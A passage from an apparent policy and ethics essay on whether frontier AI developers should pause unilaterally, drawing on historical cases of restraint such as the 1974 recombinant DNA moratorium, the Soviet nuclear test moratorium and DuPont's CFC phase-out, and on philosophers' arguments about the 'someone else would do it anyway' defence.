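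On 6 December, Amodei wrote that the American industry should not pause unless China joined. He thought the chance of that was "very low", but added, "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) notes that the pause would also have to be verifiable. If "very low" means less than 13%, a three-month trial that could succeed only with China's help would not be worthwhile under the invented payoffs. But a trial started by OpenAI, Google, xAI or Anthropic would depend first on whether the other three followed, and the leaders of all four said in September that they wanted to slow down. If the others joined and China did not, a three-month trial would use up only part of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

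## Learning from actors that held back before their rivals did

No frontier AI developer has paused long enough to show whether others would follow. In other fields, scientists, governments and companies have sometimes held back first, and their rivals' responses have ranged from matching cuts within eight days to a secret weapons programme.

### The 1974 pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already put off such an experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in postponing two types of experiment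 until someone had assessed the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was "universally observed". It lasted about seven months, until some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with containment rules. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of such research, modeled its guidelines on those rules.

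Nobody inspected the laboratories. But few groups could do the work, most of them knew one another, and a scientist who broke the moratorium could get credit for the results only by publishing them. Scientists also gave up little, since other recombinant DNA research could continue. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) notes that the techniques had no practical application yet. A year later Herbert Boyer, one of the letter's eleven signatories, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. An appeal made then would have had to persuade investors as well as scientists.

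Berg's group included inventors of the technique, who risked losing their lead, and the group committed to holding back before it knew whether anyone would join. The AI company leaders who called for a slowdown in September 2026 did not pause first.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. He added toxins three months later. The country destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years, though it kept researching defences. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that the weapons programme had only just reached fruition after 25 years of work. Even so, Nixon gave up little military strength, because the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons.

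The Soviet Union had refused to negotiate on biological weapons separately from chemical ones, but it changed its position in 1971 and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet leadership secretly expanded its programme, using a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

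Nixon's decision helped to bring about a treaty that most of the world has joined, but it did not restrain the most important rival, the Soviet Union. Inspections might have exposed Soviet cheating and also reassured Soviet officials that the United States had stopped. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If a rival cannot check that a competitor has stopped, it may give the competitor no credit for stopping.

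### The Soviet halt to nuclear tests

The Soviet moratorium of 1985 to 1987 is the closest of these cases to the limited pause that Irving proposes for AI. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, at first until the end of the year, and invited the United States to join him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* lists the extensions that followed. One was supposed to last only until the next American test. The United States tested in April 1986, but Gorbachev continued the moratorium after the nuclear accident at Chernobyl.

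The United States never joined the moratorium. It said that it could not verify compliance, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reported, and that it needed tests for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The first reason weakened during the moratorium. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a ban. Van der Vink and Paine, writing about the test negotiations of the 1980s, argue that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties of monitoring in order to keep testing. But better monitoring would not have removed the second reason, because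 a government that thinks it needs to test will keep testing however well it can monitor its rival.

In a secret memorandum, the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), seven senior Soviet officials counted 23 American tests since the moratorium began and warned that holding back any longer "might cause harm to our security". They still thought the moratorium had been of great political importance. To preserve goodwill, they proposed to resume testing only after the first American test of 1987, test about as often as before, and stop again whenever the United States did.

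The Soviet Union resumed testing in late February 1987, three weeks after an American test. By mid-September it had carried out 16 tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*, so the long break had evidently not made it hard to start again. The officials' own papers describe a failed trial that did some damage, but none that lasted. An AI developer that held back could suffer lasting damage, because a few months can decide who leads in AI, whereas nuclear arsenals change slowly.

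The moratorium had some effect on American politics. *Nuclear explosions*, by Fieldhouse and Norris, describes growing pressure on the United States, at home and abroad, to stop testing or at least reopen talks. Owens, who wanted the tests to continue, worried in *U.S. Nuclear Testing* (1987) about a bill in Congress to stop funding all but the smallest ones. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to begin full negotiations. Gorbachev halted tests again in October 1991, and this time Congress suspended American tests within a year. By 2007, according to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan were also refraining from testing, although the comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996 had still not entered into force.

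It is hard to say how much the first moratorium contributed to this, because the Cold War ended in between. Even if it contributed a lot, the United States took seven years to follow, and a response that slow would not help an AI developer with a lead of a few months.

### The 1991 cuts in tactical nuclear weapons

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and short-range nuclear missiles on land, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Koch, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls the approach "unilateral-reciprocal", meaning that the United States would act whatever the Soviet Union did, but challenged it to do the same. Gorbachev announced comparable cuts eight days later, in a speech in which he also halted nuclear tests. When Bush announced further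 cuts the following January, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia responded the next day. Koch reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest reduction the country had made in so short a time.

Two circumstances made this much easier than stopping nuclear tests in 1985. After the Soviet Union's alliance in Europe collapsed, the United States had little use for short-range weapons there, and after a failed coup in Moscow that August, it worried about who might end up with the Soviet ones. Gorbachev also already wanted the cuts. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. By then the two governments were close to an assurance game, and Bush removed the Soviet side's doubt by going first.

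Neither country could inspect the other's cuts, and American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out everything it promised. But neither had much reason to worry about a few hidden artillery shells while both still had thousands of long-range warheads.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The American company DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

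Others held back long before DuPont did. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other large companies followed. The American government banned most such uses in 1978. European producers kept selling CFCs for spray cans, and Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban. This is good evidence that acting alone can be expensive. But DuPont later acknowledged that the American restrictions helped keep world production below its 1974 peak until 1983, by which time growth in other uses had made up the difference.

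From 1980 DuPont led the industry's opposition to further American controls on CFCs and argued that any new ones should be international. In September 1986 it endorsed a treaty, saying that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". AI developers say much the same today. DuPont's concern was reasonable, since its European rivals had already taken business from it once. Yet it did little to prepare for a ban on CFCs. Smith (1998) found that the company spent nothing on developing substitutes in the early 1980s. Substitutes would cost 5 to 10 times as much as the main CFCs, so customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were legal.

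Several things changed DuPont's position. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. A lawsuit by the NRDC had led the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to agree to decide on new domestic limits, and according to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the government knew that limits applying only to American companies would put them at a disadvantage. Maxwell and Briscoe add that CFCs had become barely profitable, and that DuPont expected to do well in the market for substitutes that a treaty would create. In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to cut production and imports of certain CFCs "to 50 percent of 1986 levels by 1998", according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993).

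DuPont went beyond the treaty's requirements only after governments had signed it. On 4 March 1988, its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reported that the company gave no date but urged other producers to join it. A DuPont vice-president had argued inside the company that if DuPont did not go first, a competitor would. Within weeks, makers of foam food packaging promised to switch to safer chemicals by the end of the year. In 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

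A manager at ICI, a British rival, said that everyone could already see the end of CFCs coming, so DuPont's promise to stop making them may have mattered less than it seemed. DuPont was also slow to keep its promise. Smith reports that the company was still making CFCs in 1995, at the American government's request, and that it said stopping alone would be irresponsible, while admitting that this would not meaningfully affect its finances.

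### What separated the successes from the failures

| Case | Few actors | Compliance visible | Substitute available | Government ready to act | Little to gain by carrying on | Rivals' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Partly | Other experiments | Yes | Yes, for a few months | All held back |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Yes | No | Nuclear weapons | Partly | Not in Soviet eyes | Signed a treaty, then cheated |
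| Nuclear tests, 1985 | Yes | Mostly | No | No | Not in American eyes | Carried on openly |
| Tactical weapons, 1991 | Yes | Partly | Other weapons | Yes | Yes | Matching cuts in eight days |
| CFCs, from 1986 | Yes | Mostly | Yes, at a higher price | Yes | Less and less | Treaty, then phase-out |

The last condition fits the results best. Rivals followed when they no longer much valued what they were giving up, and they carried on or cheated when they still valued it. Being able to check on the other side helped but did not decide whether a rival followed. The United States ignored a moratorium it could largely monitor, while Gorbachev matched cuts he could not inspect.

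These five cases cannot show how often restraint works, because they are well known and were chosen to be instructive, while many attempts that nobody answered have probably been forgotten. Even if the five were a random sample and three counted as successes, the usual 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. The cases are also not independent, since three involve the same two superpowers, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions. They disprove the claim that rivals never follow, but a developer deciding whether to try a pause cannot use them to estimate the chance that its rivals will.

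### Which conditions hold for AI developers in 2026

The leading AI developers are few enough that a slowdown could begin with them. Maxwell and Briscoe count fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers, and about as many American companies work at or near the AI frontier. But dozens of Chinese developers follow some months behind. The ozone treaty had a similar problem, because CFC use was growing quickly in developing countries that had little reason to join. In 1990 richer countries set up a fund to help them, and China and India joined the treaty over the next two years. An AI slowdown would probably also have to offer the followers something if it is to last.

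Compliance is much harder to see in AI development than with nuclear tests or CFCs. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away. The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol* recounts how scientists noticed a banned CFC increasing in the atmosphere after someone began making it again, and followed the clues to China. Outsiders can see a large data centre too, but not whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Without embedded evaluators, a secret training run would be hard to detect, as the Soviet biological weapons programme was.

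In the short run, a developer that pauses is better placed than a chemical company that closes its factories, because it can go on selling its existing models. But it has no substitute for the much larger income it expects from future models. Strict safety rules could create one by favouring whichever company is best at making models safe, much as the Montreal Protocol favoured companies that could make substitutes for CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliances coalitions of "the green and the greedy". DuPont expected to profit from the Protocol, and it was still a good treaty. So even if David Sacks is right to suspect that AI companies want rules that favour them, that would not show that the rules are bad.

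The American government is not ready to limit the speed of AI research, but this could change. Ronald Reagan's government did not favor wider controls on CFCs in the early 1980s, yet it signed the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists discovered the ozone hole. The Hugging Face incident alarmed the heads of the AI companies, but it has not had a comparable effect on governments.

AI differs most from the successful cases in how much a rival could gain by carrying on. The biologists of 1974 had nothing to sell, and CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales. Anthropic, by contrast, gets most of its income from its frontier models. If models can speed up the development of their successors, a developer that cheated by working in secret for a few months could also gain a lead that keeps growing.

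If the AI leaders who called for a slowdown are as sincere as Gorbachev was when he proposed cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, their companies might quickly follow one that stopped first. But Reagan's government kept testing throughout the Soviet moratorium, even though it too had accepted a complete test ban as a long-term goal.

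## Deciding whether "someone else would do it anyway" justifies taking part

Suppose a developer is right that its rivals would carry on without it, that the world would be in more danger if it stopped, and that it has no better option than continuing. It still needs a moral principle that permits people to take part in a dangerous activity because others would do it anyway. Philosophers have argued about such principles for more than fifty years, often using weapons research as the example.

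Bernard Williams described the best-known case in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and the family is under strain because his wife has to support them. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will continue whatever George does, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably push the research faster.

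Anyone who judges only by results will tell George to take the job, since his family gets an income and the weapons come more slowly. Williams disagreed. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what we fail to stop others doing. If George had to set aside his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans meant that doing so would produce better results, he would also lose his integrity, because his actions would no longer come from his beliefs.

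George's case fits a researcher with a job offer from Anthropic or OpenAI better than it fits the companies themselves. A company is like the laboratory, because it creates the jobs and decides what the research is for. When it says that someone else would do the work anyway, it is like a weapons laboratory arguing that it may stay open because a rival would otherwise hire its chemists. It would also be harsh to blame George for accepting because he badly needs the money, an excuse the founders of an AI company don't have.

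### Judging by the difference one makes

Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, observed that most people are unlikely to take "someone else will" very seriously as an argument. But he thought that anyone who judges actions mainly or only by their consequences, as he was inclined to do, would find it very hard to answer. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of ethics course notes from Pomona College, Glover held that an act that really makes no difference isn't wrong. He added that people often claim to make no difference when they make a small or indirect one.

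Glover imagined a hundred bandits robbing a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. If every bandit takes one bean from each bowl, no villager can notice what any single bandit took, but all the lunches are gone. He counts each bandit as having stolen 100 beans, a whole lunch. A developer's decisions can add up in the same way. Publishing a method or ordering more chips may speed up AI by too little to measure. But if a hundred such decisions by six companies bring a dangerous system forward by 50 days, each decision accounts for half a day on average.

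Small acts can also set off what Glover called a spiral. A political party that loses some of its voters looks less worth voting for, so it loses more. Safety policies could decline in the same way if each company weakened its own after seeing a competitor do so, and a pause could spread similarly.

A developer that has allowed for all these effects may still find that the world is safer with it in the race. In the earlier invented example, the total risk of catastrophe was 10% if the developer stayed in and 12% if it stopped alone. Its own system accounted for 2.5 of those 10 percentage points, because the system had a 50% chance of being first and, if first, a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who judges the developer by the difference it makes counts only the fall from 12% to 10% and ignores the 2.5 points.

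The same method reduces the credit a developer can claim for its good work. MacAskill (2014), who writes about choosing a career to help others, compares what a person would achieve in a job with what would happen if somebody else took it. A charity worker who takes the place of someone almost as good adds only the difference between what the two would achieve. So a company that discounts the harm it does because rivals would do it anyway must also discount its safety research by whatever part those rivals would have done.

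This approach has a problem even when the estimates are right. Suppose three equally careful developers are each certain that the other two will never stop, and that leaving would not reduce the danger. Under this approach, each may continue, and nobody has done anything wrong even if one of them causes a disaster that the three could have prevented by stopping together.

### Harm that several parties cause together

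Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this kind of conclusion rests on a mistake. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither gunman makes a difference to whether he dies. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. He held that the people who do the harm are the smallest group who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently, which in this case means both gunmen.

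Suppose each of three developers would build a dangerous system if the other two stopped. They can prevent it only if all three stop, so all three belong to the group, and none can defend itself by pointing out that the other two would have gone ahead.

Another of Parfit's cases is more favorable to a developer. Someone has poisoned a man, who will soon die in pain. A second person kills him at once, as an unavoidable side effect of saving somebody else's life. Parfit held that only the poisoner harms the man, because the second person would not have killed him without the poison. Suppose developer A would stop if its rivals B and C did, but B and C would race whatever happened. B and C could have ended the race by stopping, because A would have stopped too. By Parfit's test, then, only B and C do the harm.

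Developer A can't justify taking part by saying "someone else would do it anyway" if developers B and C are also willing to stop. If each of the three would stop once the other two did, any two could end the race by stopping, and A belongs to two of the three possible pairs. If the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI meant their September statements, none of their companies can put all the responsibility on the others.

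The philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that belonging to a harmful group is enough to explain why someone should stop taking part. If the harm will be just as great without her, telling her that she is one of the people causing it doesn't explain what good stopping would do. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky suggests that an act can help to bring about a result that would have happened without it, as long as the result might still fail to happen because there are too few such acts. For example, a vote for a candidate who may lose can help her win, even if she turns out to win by thousands of votes.

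On Nefsky's account, a developer that pauses can help bring about a general slowdown if a slowdown is possible but might fail because too few companies pause. That seems to be the situation in late 2026. If rivals were certain to keep racing, though, this account would give the developer no reason to stop.

Parfit thought people ought to do their part in a joint effort when they believe that enough others will do theirs, so his view doesn't require a company to stop if it has no hope that others will join it. A developer that lowers the total risk also differs from the second gunman, whose shot helps nobody. Parfit's argument is therefore strongest against a developer that defends itself by saying that stopping would be futile.

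### Complicity in what rivals do

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are responsible for what they intentionally take part in. Thousands of airmen took part in the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed behind. Kutz thinks each is accountable for the destruction because each meant to do his part in the raid. An engineer who knowingly helps train a dangerous model is responsible for it in the same way, even if the company could easily replace her.

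It is harder to hold a company responsible for a rival's model on these grounds, since rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic are not trying to do something together. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin also cover people who contribute to a wrong without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. How much blame they deserve depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly they contributed, and how important their contribution was. A company that publishes a method for making models more capable contributes to what its rivals build with that method, even though it would rather they failed.

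Lepora and Goodin think that contributing to a wrong can sometimes be the best thing to do. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, people who had organised it controlled refugee camps in Zaire and diverted the aid sent there. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left the camps that November in protest, while other aid workers stayed to treat the sick. Those who stayed could argue, as a careful developer does, that more people would suffer if they left.

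But the aid workers brought medicine and food that other people misused, whereas an AI developer's own product may cause the catastrophe. If it does, the company has done the harm itself, rather than helped someone else do it. Its rivals' recklessness might explain why it took the risk, but the company is still responsible for the harm.

### Dirty hands

Michael Walzer argued in 1973 that a person can do the right thing and still be guilty. In his example, a newly elected leader must decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where his group has hidden bombs in apartment buildings. The leader believes torture is always wrong, but orders it to save the residents. Walzer thinks the leader may be right to give the order, but still commits a moral crime by doing so. A good leader knows he is guilty and is willing to accept punishment, though usually nobody can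 impose it.

A developer could admit that it wrongs people by endangering them, and say that it would do worse by leaving the field to others. This is more candid than claiming to be innocent, and it commits the company to more, because someone with dirty hands owes something to the people he has wronged and shouldn't treat the act as a success. Raising $81 billion in a share sale is hard to reconcile with this attitude unless the company can show what it has given up because of the danger.

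Walzer's leader also acts for citizens who elected him and can vote him out, whereas the public did not elect the heads of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Someone can therefore accept that politicians must sometimes dirty their hands and still deny that a private company is entitled to make that choice on everyone's behalf.

### Risks that people have not accepted

Most of the people frontier AI endangers never agreed to the risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that everyone has a right not to be put in danger by others, unless the danger is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for instance, but most pedestrians also travel by road or buy goods that came by road, and all drivers must follow the same rules. No comparable system exists for frontier AI. People get some of its benefits but have little say in how much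 danger they must accept in return.

The 2.5 points of risk from the developer's own system now matter again. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, they amount to about 200 million expected deaths. By staying, the developer adds those 2.5 points and reduces the risk from its rivals by 4.5. Many people who think it wrong to kill one person to save two would consider that a bad trade.

The developer can reply, with good reason, that it isn't sacrificing some people for the sake of others. The same people bear both risks, and if the estimates are right, each person's chance of dying falls from 12% to 10%. A surgeon makes a similar choice when she operates on an unconscious patient who would probably die otherwise. The operation could kill him, but she can reasonably assume he would agree to it.

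However, the surgeon may guess what the patient wants only because she can't ask him. If he is awake and refuses, she must not operate, even if he is making a mistake. Governments could ask the public. Many people might reject both 10% and 12% and insist on the 1% that would remain if every developer stopped. No single company can offer them that, but a company that assumes they consent to 10% should at least tell them about the 1%.

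### Green's five conditions

Ronald Green, an American ethicist, tried to say exactly when other people's conduct justifies one's own. In *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991) he considered managers whose competitors do something widespread but undesirable, and proposed five conditions, which other considerations can still outweigh. In paraphrase, they are:

1. Refraining would unavoidably do significant harm to oneself or to people one is responsible for.
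2. Going along would not do others as much harm as that, or more.
3. Going along would not lead others to behave in the same way or worse.
4. Refraining would not lead others to refrain.
5. Refraining would unavoidably lead others to do as much harm or more.

*Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), a reply in the same issue, points out that children often try this argument on their parents, without success. It is also an odd argument for a frontier AI developer to use. One honest firm changes very little when thousands of others pay bribes, but there are only about half a dozen leading AI companies, so each is a large part of the "everyone" it cites.

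On condition 1, Green counts economic hardship as unavoidable if every way of escaping it would lead to something worse, such as going out of business. For Anthropic, this condition might cover a refusal to stop for years, but not a refusal to wait two months.

Condition 2 concerns the balance between the harm a developer avoids by taking part and the harm it does. By carrying on, a developer avoids losing money and perhaps its place in the race, but it risks other people's lives. A developer that believes its own warnings can't meet this condition by citing the losses it would suffer if it held back. It has to argue that it prevents more harm than it causes, and that argument depends on condition 5.

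For condition 3, Green treats conduct as if it followed a public rule, so a manager must consider what would happen if everyone knew what he was doing and why. AI developers publish their reasons, so their competitors do know. If Anthropic may keep building because it considers itself more careful than OpenAI, Meta may do the same because it considers itself more careful than xAI, and a start-up may enter the race because it considers itself more careful than all of them. Unless outsiders check who is right, the rule encourages more companies to race.

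Nobody knows whether condition 4 holds. Until a developer tries a limited pause, none can confidently say that its restraint would have no effect.

Condition 5 is the harm-reduction version of the developer's defence. Green accepts its logic, but his historical example shows how badly people can misjudge the facts. Leaders of Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe frequently argued that if they refused to cooperate, the Germans would take control and the Jewish people would suffer even more. Green writes that events usually proved them tragically mistaken. Unlike AI companies, these leaders were acting under extreme coercion, so the example is relevant only to how reliable such forecasts are.

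Green also insists that condition 5 cannot be applied on its own. In another of Williams's cases, a murderer offers to spare a group of captives if a visitor will kill one of them. Green objects that accepting the offer makes it more attractive to use other people as killers in future. Similarly, if careful developers always keep building because someone else is reckless, one reckless company can keep them all racing.

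No frontier developer has yet met all of Green's conditions. Condition 5 may well hold for the most careful company, but condition 3 is doubtful for every developer and condition 4 is untested.

### The quarrel over Scott Alexander's essay

In the late 2026 debate among writers on AI safety, Mowshowitz answered *Against SURA* by saying that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should "maybe stop doing that", and that they need a very good reason not to. He isn't a deontologist (someone who thinks that certain acts are wrong even when they have good results), but he thinks that building such a thing looks evil by a deontologist's standards. His position puts the burden of proof on the developer but allows that the developer could meet it.

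In a separate post, *What Deontological Bars?*, Alexander tried to work out which acts a person must not do even for a good cause. Assassinating an elected leader is one, because far more people think they can foresee good results from it than really can. He first considered the rule that people should act as they would want everyone to act, but this would require Ukraine to abolish its army. He ended up with an exception for norms that have broken down so badly that a person who followed them would be cooperating with an enemy who didn't.

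Alexander thinks the norm against supporting AI companies has completely broken down, since the companies already have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. He therefore thinks it is morally acceptable to support the least irresponsible company. But he admits that the same reasoning would justify becoming a concentration camp guard with the intention of being slightly less brutal than the other guards.

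He runs into this difficulty because he treats an army and a camp guard alike. Ukraine's soldiers fight people who are attacking their country, whereas the guard hurts prisoners who threaten nobody. An attacker who breaks a rule can't complain when his victim stops following it. The prisoners have broken no rule, and they keep their rights however cruel other guards are. A frontier developer mostly endangers people who are not its rivals, which puts it closer to the guard. But the developer differs from the guard, who is helping to run the camp, if it is working to make the whole industry safer.

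*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a response to Alexander, proposes that a moral bar applies only to people who themselves believe that the company they support has a fairly high chance of causing great harm. An executive who warns of catastrophe and builds AI anyway may therefore be breaking a rule, but one who sincerely thinks AI is harmless is not. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, as long as the second executive took care to find out whether AI is dangerous, but it would be a bad rule for an industry because it would reward companies for not investigating the danger. A commenter also objects that a rule with so many conditions is too unclear for a community to coordinate around.

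Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He thinks people should treat others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. He argues that the plan fails this test because it amounts to racing on the belief that "we are the good guys", which people on every side can hold about themselves. He considers it functionally the same as the openly domineering plans of some technologists, although Alexander's tone is much more thoughtful.

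Vitalik supports this with one of Alexander's own essays from the 2010s, which called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one, because it works equally well for anybody. A head start in AI is symmetric in this sense. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Vitalik expects companies that all call themselves safety-focused to start treating one another's speed or weaker safeguards as threats. The pressure to stay ahead could then reward secrecy and lead each company to trust fewer people.

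His objection is strong against a developer that trusts its own good character, but weaker against one that outsiders have tested. Any company can call itself careful and keep racing. A careless company couldn't use a rule that lets developers continue only if independent evaluators find them much more careful than others. The evaluators would have to be strict and cover Chinese developers on the same terms as American ones.

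Alexander replied that the better side has no duty to surrender when bargaining for a mutual pause fails. In comparisons that Pace quotes, Alexander says he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil in American politics, would not ask Ukraine to give up its defence, would not want a country to scrap all its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs, and stays on Twitter although he thinks it is terrible.

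Pace thinks these comparisons leave out what makes AI companies objectionable, and suggests four others. In the first, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, so a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In the second, a country stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction so that it can seize power before a worse country does. In the third, a new social network is killing its users, and some people build an equally deadly competitor that they promise to fix once everyone has joined. In the fourth, a company that works on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than the competition.

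These examples correct a fault in Alexander's. Ukraine's army and the Democratic Party don't threaten to kill everyone, but frontier AI might, by its developers' own account. Pace's militia and nuclear stockpile cases have a different weakness. In both, a government has already stopped the worse party and is deciding what to do about the other. Frontier developers defend themselves by saying that nobody has stopped their rivals. So these two cases support having a government stop every developer more than they support having one company stop alone.

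A better comparison might be the backfire that firefighters light to burn off the fuel in front of a wildfire. A backfire can destroy the houses it is meant to protect, and it makes sense only if the wildfire is coming and there is no safer way to stop it. But firefighters have training and public authority, and a commander can forbid them to light one. A homeowner who lights one on his neighbours' land because he trusts himself with fire more than he trusts them has no such authority, even if his plan would work.

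### Joining a race and staying in one

Alexander's comparisons all concern someone who is already taking part and might leave, while Pace's all concern someone who enters. Both could be right, because joining a race and staying in one have different effects.

A company that joins the race gives the others one more competitor to outrun, which made a catastrophe considerably more likely in Gan's model. If the company later leaves, the others may not slow down again, and its researchers may go to work for them. A developer could therefore have been wrong to join and still be right not to leave today. But it should leave as soon as it safely can, and developing AI carefully in the meantime doesn't excuse its decision to join.

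Alexander's exception for broken norms has the odd result that each company that joins the race makes it easier for the next one to justify joining. Companies that have raced for years have a weaker claim to the exception than newcomers do, because they helped to break the norm. OpenAI and Anthropic both entered in the name of safety, and each is now one of the rivals that the other says won't stop.

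Someone who was right to join a project may also be wrong to stay on it later. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who worked for years to get research on an atomic bomb started because he feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 it was becoming clear that Germany would not, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project. Almost everyone else stayed, and some said later that they had hardly considered leaving.

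Philosophy Now adds that a weapon's design outlasts the emergency that justified it, and that others can later use it for purposes its inventor would never have accepted. The same is true of methods for building more capable AI. A developer that justifies its work by its lead over careless rivals should remember that those rivals will probably be using much of that work within a year.

To stay in the AI race, a frontier developer has to train a stronger model every few months, which puts new pressure on its rivals each time. Each decision to train a model is therefore partly a decision to join the race again, and a justification that was good for the last model may not cover the next one.

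### When the argument justifies, excuses or fails

"Someone else would do it anyway" can justify a developer in continuing to take part, but only in narrow circumstances. Outsiders must find the developer much more careful than its rivals, and the rivals must be unwilling to stop even if it offered to stop with them. Its participation must also reduce the risk to the people it endangers by more than the likely error in the risk estimate. A fall from 12% to 10% would almost certainly be too small. The developer must go no faster than this reduction requires. Even then, it would lack the public's consent, so it could claim only a provisional permission, which would end when a government able to stop the others told everyone to stop.

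Other developers can claim at most an excuse. Green gives incapacity and ignorance as possible grounds for one. A company would have such an excuse if it let outsiders test its safety and reasonably but wrongly concluded that it was the most careful developer. So might a junior engineer who believed what her managers told her. Competitive pressure is a much weaker excuse when lives are at stake. English law doesn't accept even a threat of death as a defence to murder. The comparison is imperfect because developers don't intend to kill anyone, but they risk only a loss of business if they refuse to take part.

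The argument fails if a developer says only that stopping would be futile, because its own interests can't justify exposing other people to a risk of death without asking them. It also fails for a company less careful than the leaders, whether American or Chinese, because companies like it are the leaders' reason for racing.

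## Working out what a developer owes while its rivals race

A developer that is permitted to keep building while its rivals race still has duties, just as an ambulance driver who is permitted to run a red light must still sound the siren, look both ways, and obey the lights again once the patient is out of danger. Philosophers who work on partial compliance ask what people owe when others don't do their share, and business ethicists ask much the same about firms whose competitors cut corners.

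### Hobbes on wanting peace before it is safe

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes imagined people living without a government strong enough to protect them from one another. He thought reason gives them rules for living in peace, such as keeping agreements and claiming no more liberty than they would allow others. These rules always bind people in conscience (*in foro interno*), so everyone must want them to take effect. But they do not always bind people's conduct (*in foro externo*), because a person who followed them where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others".

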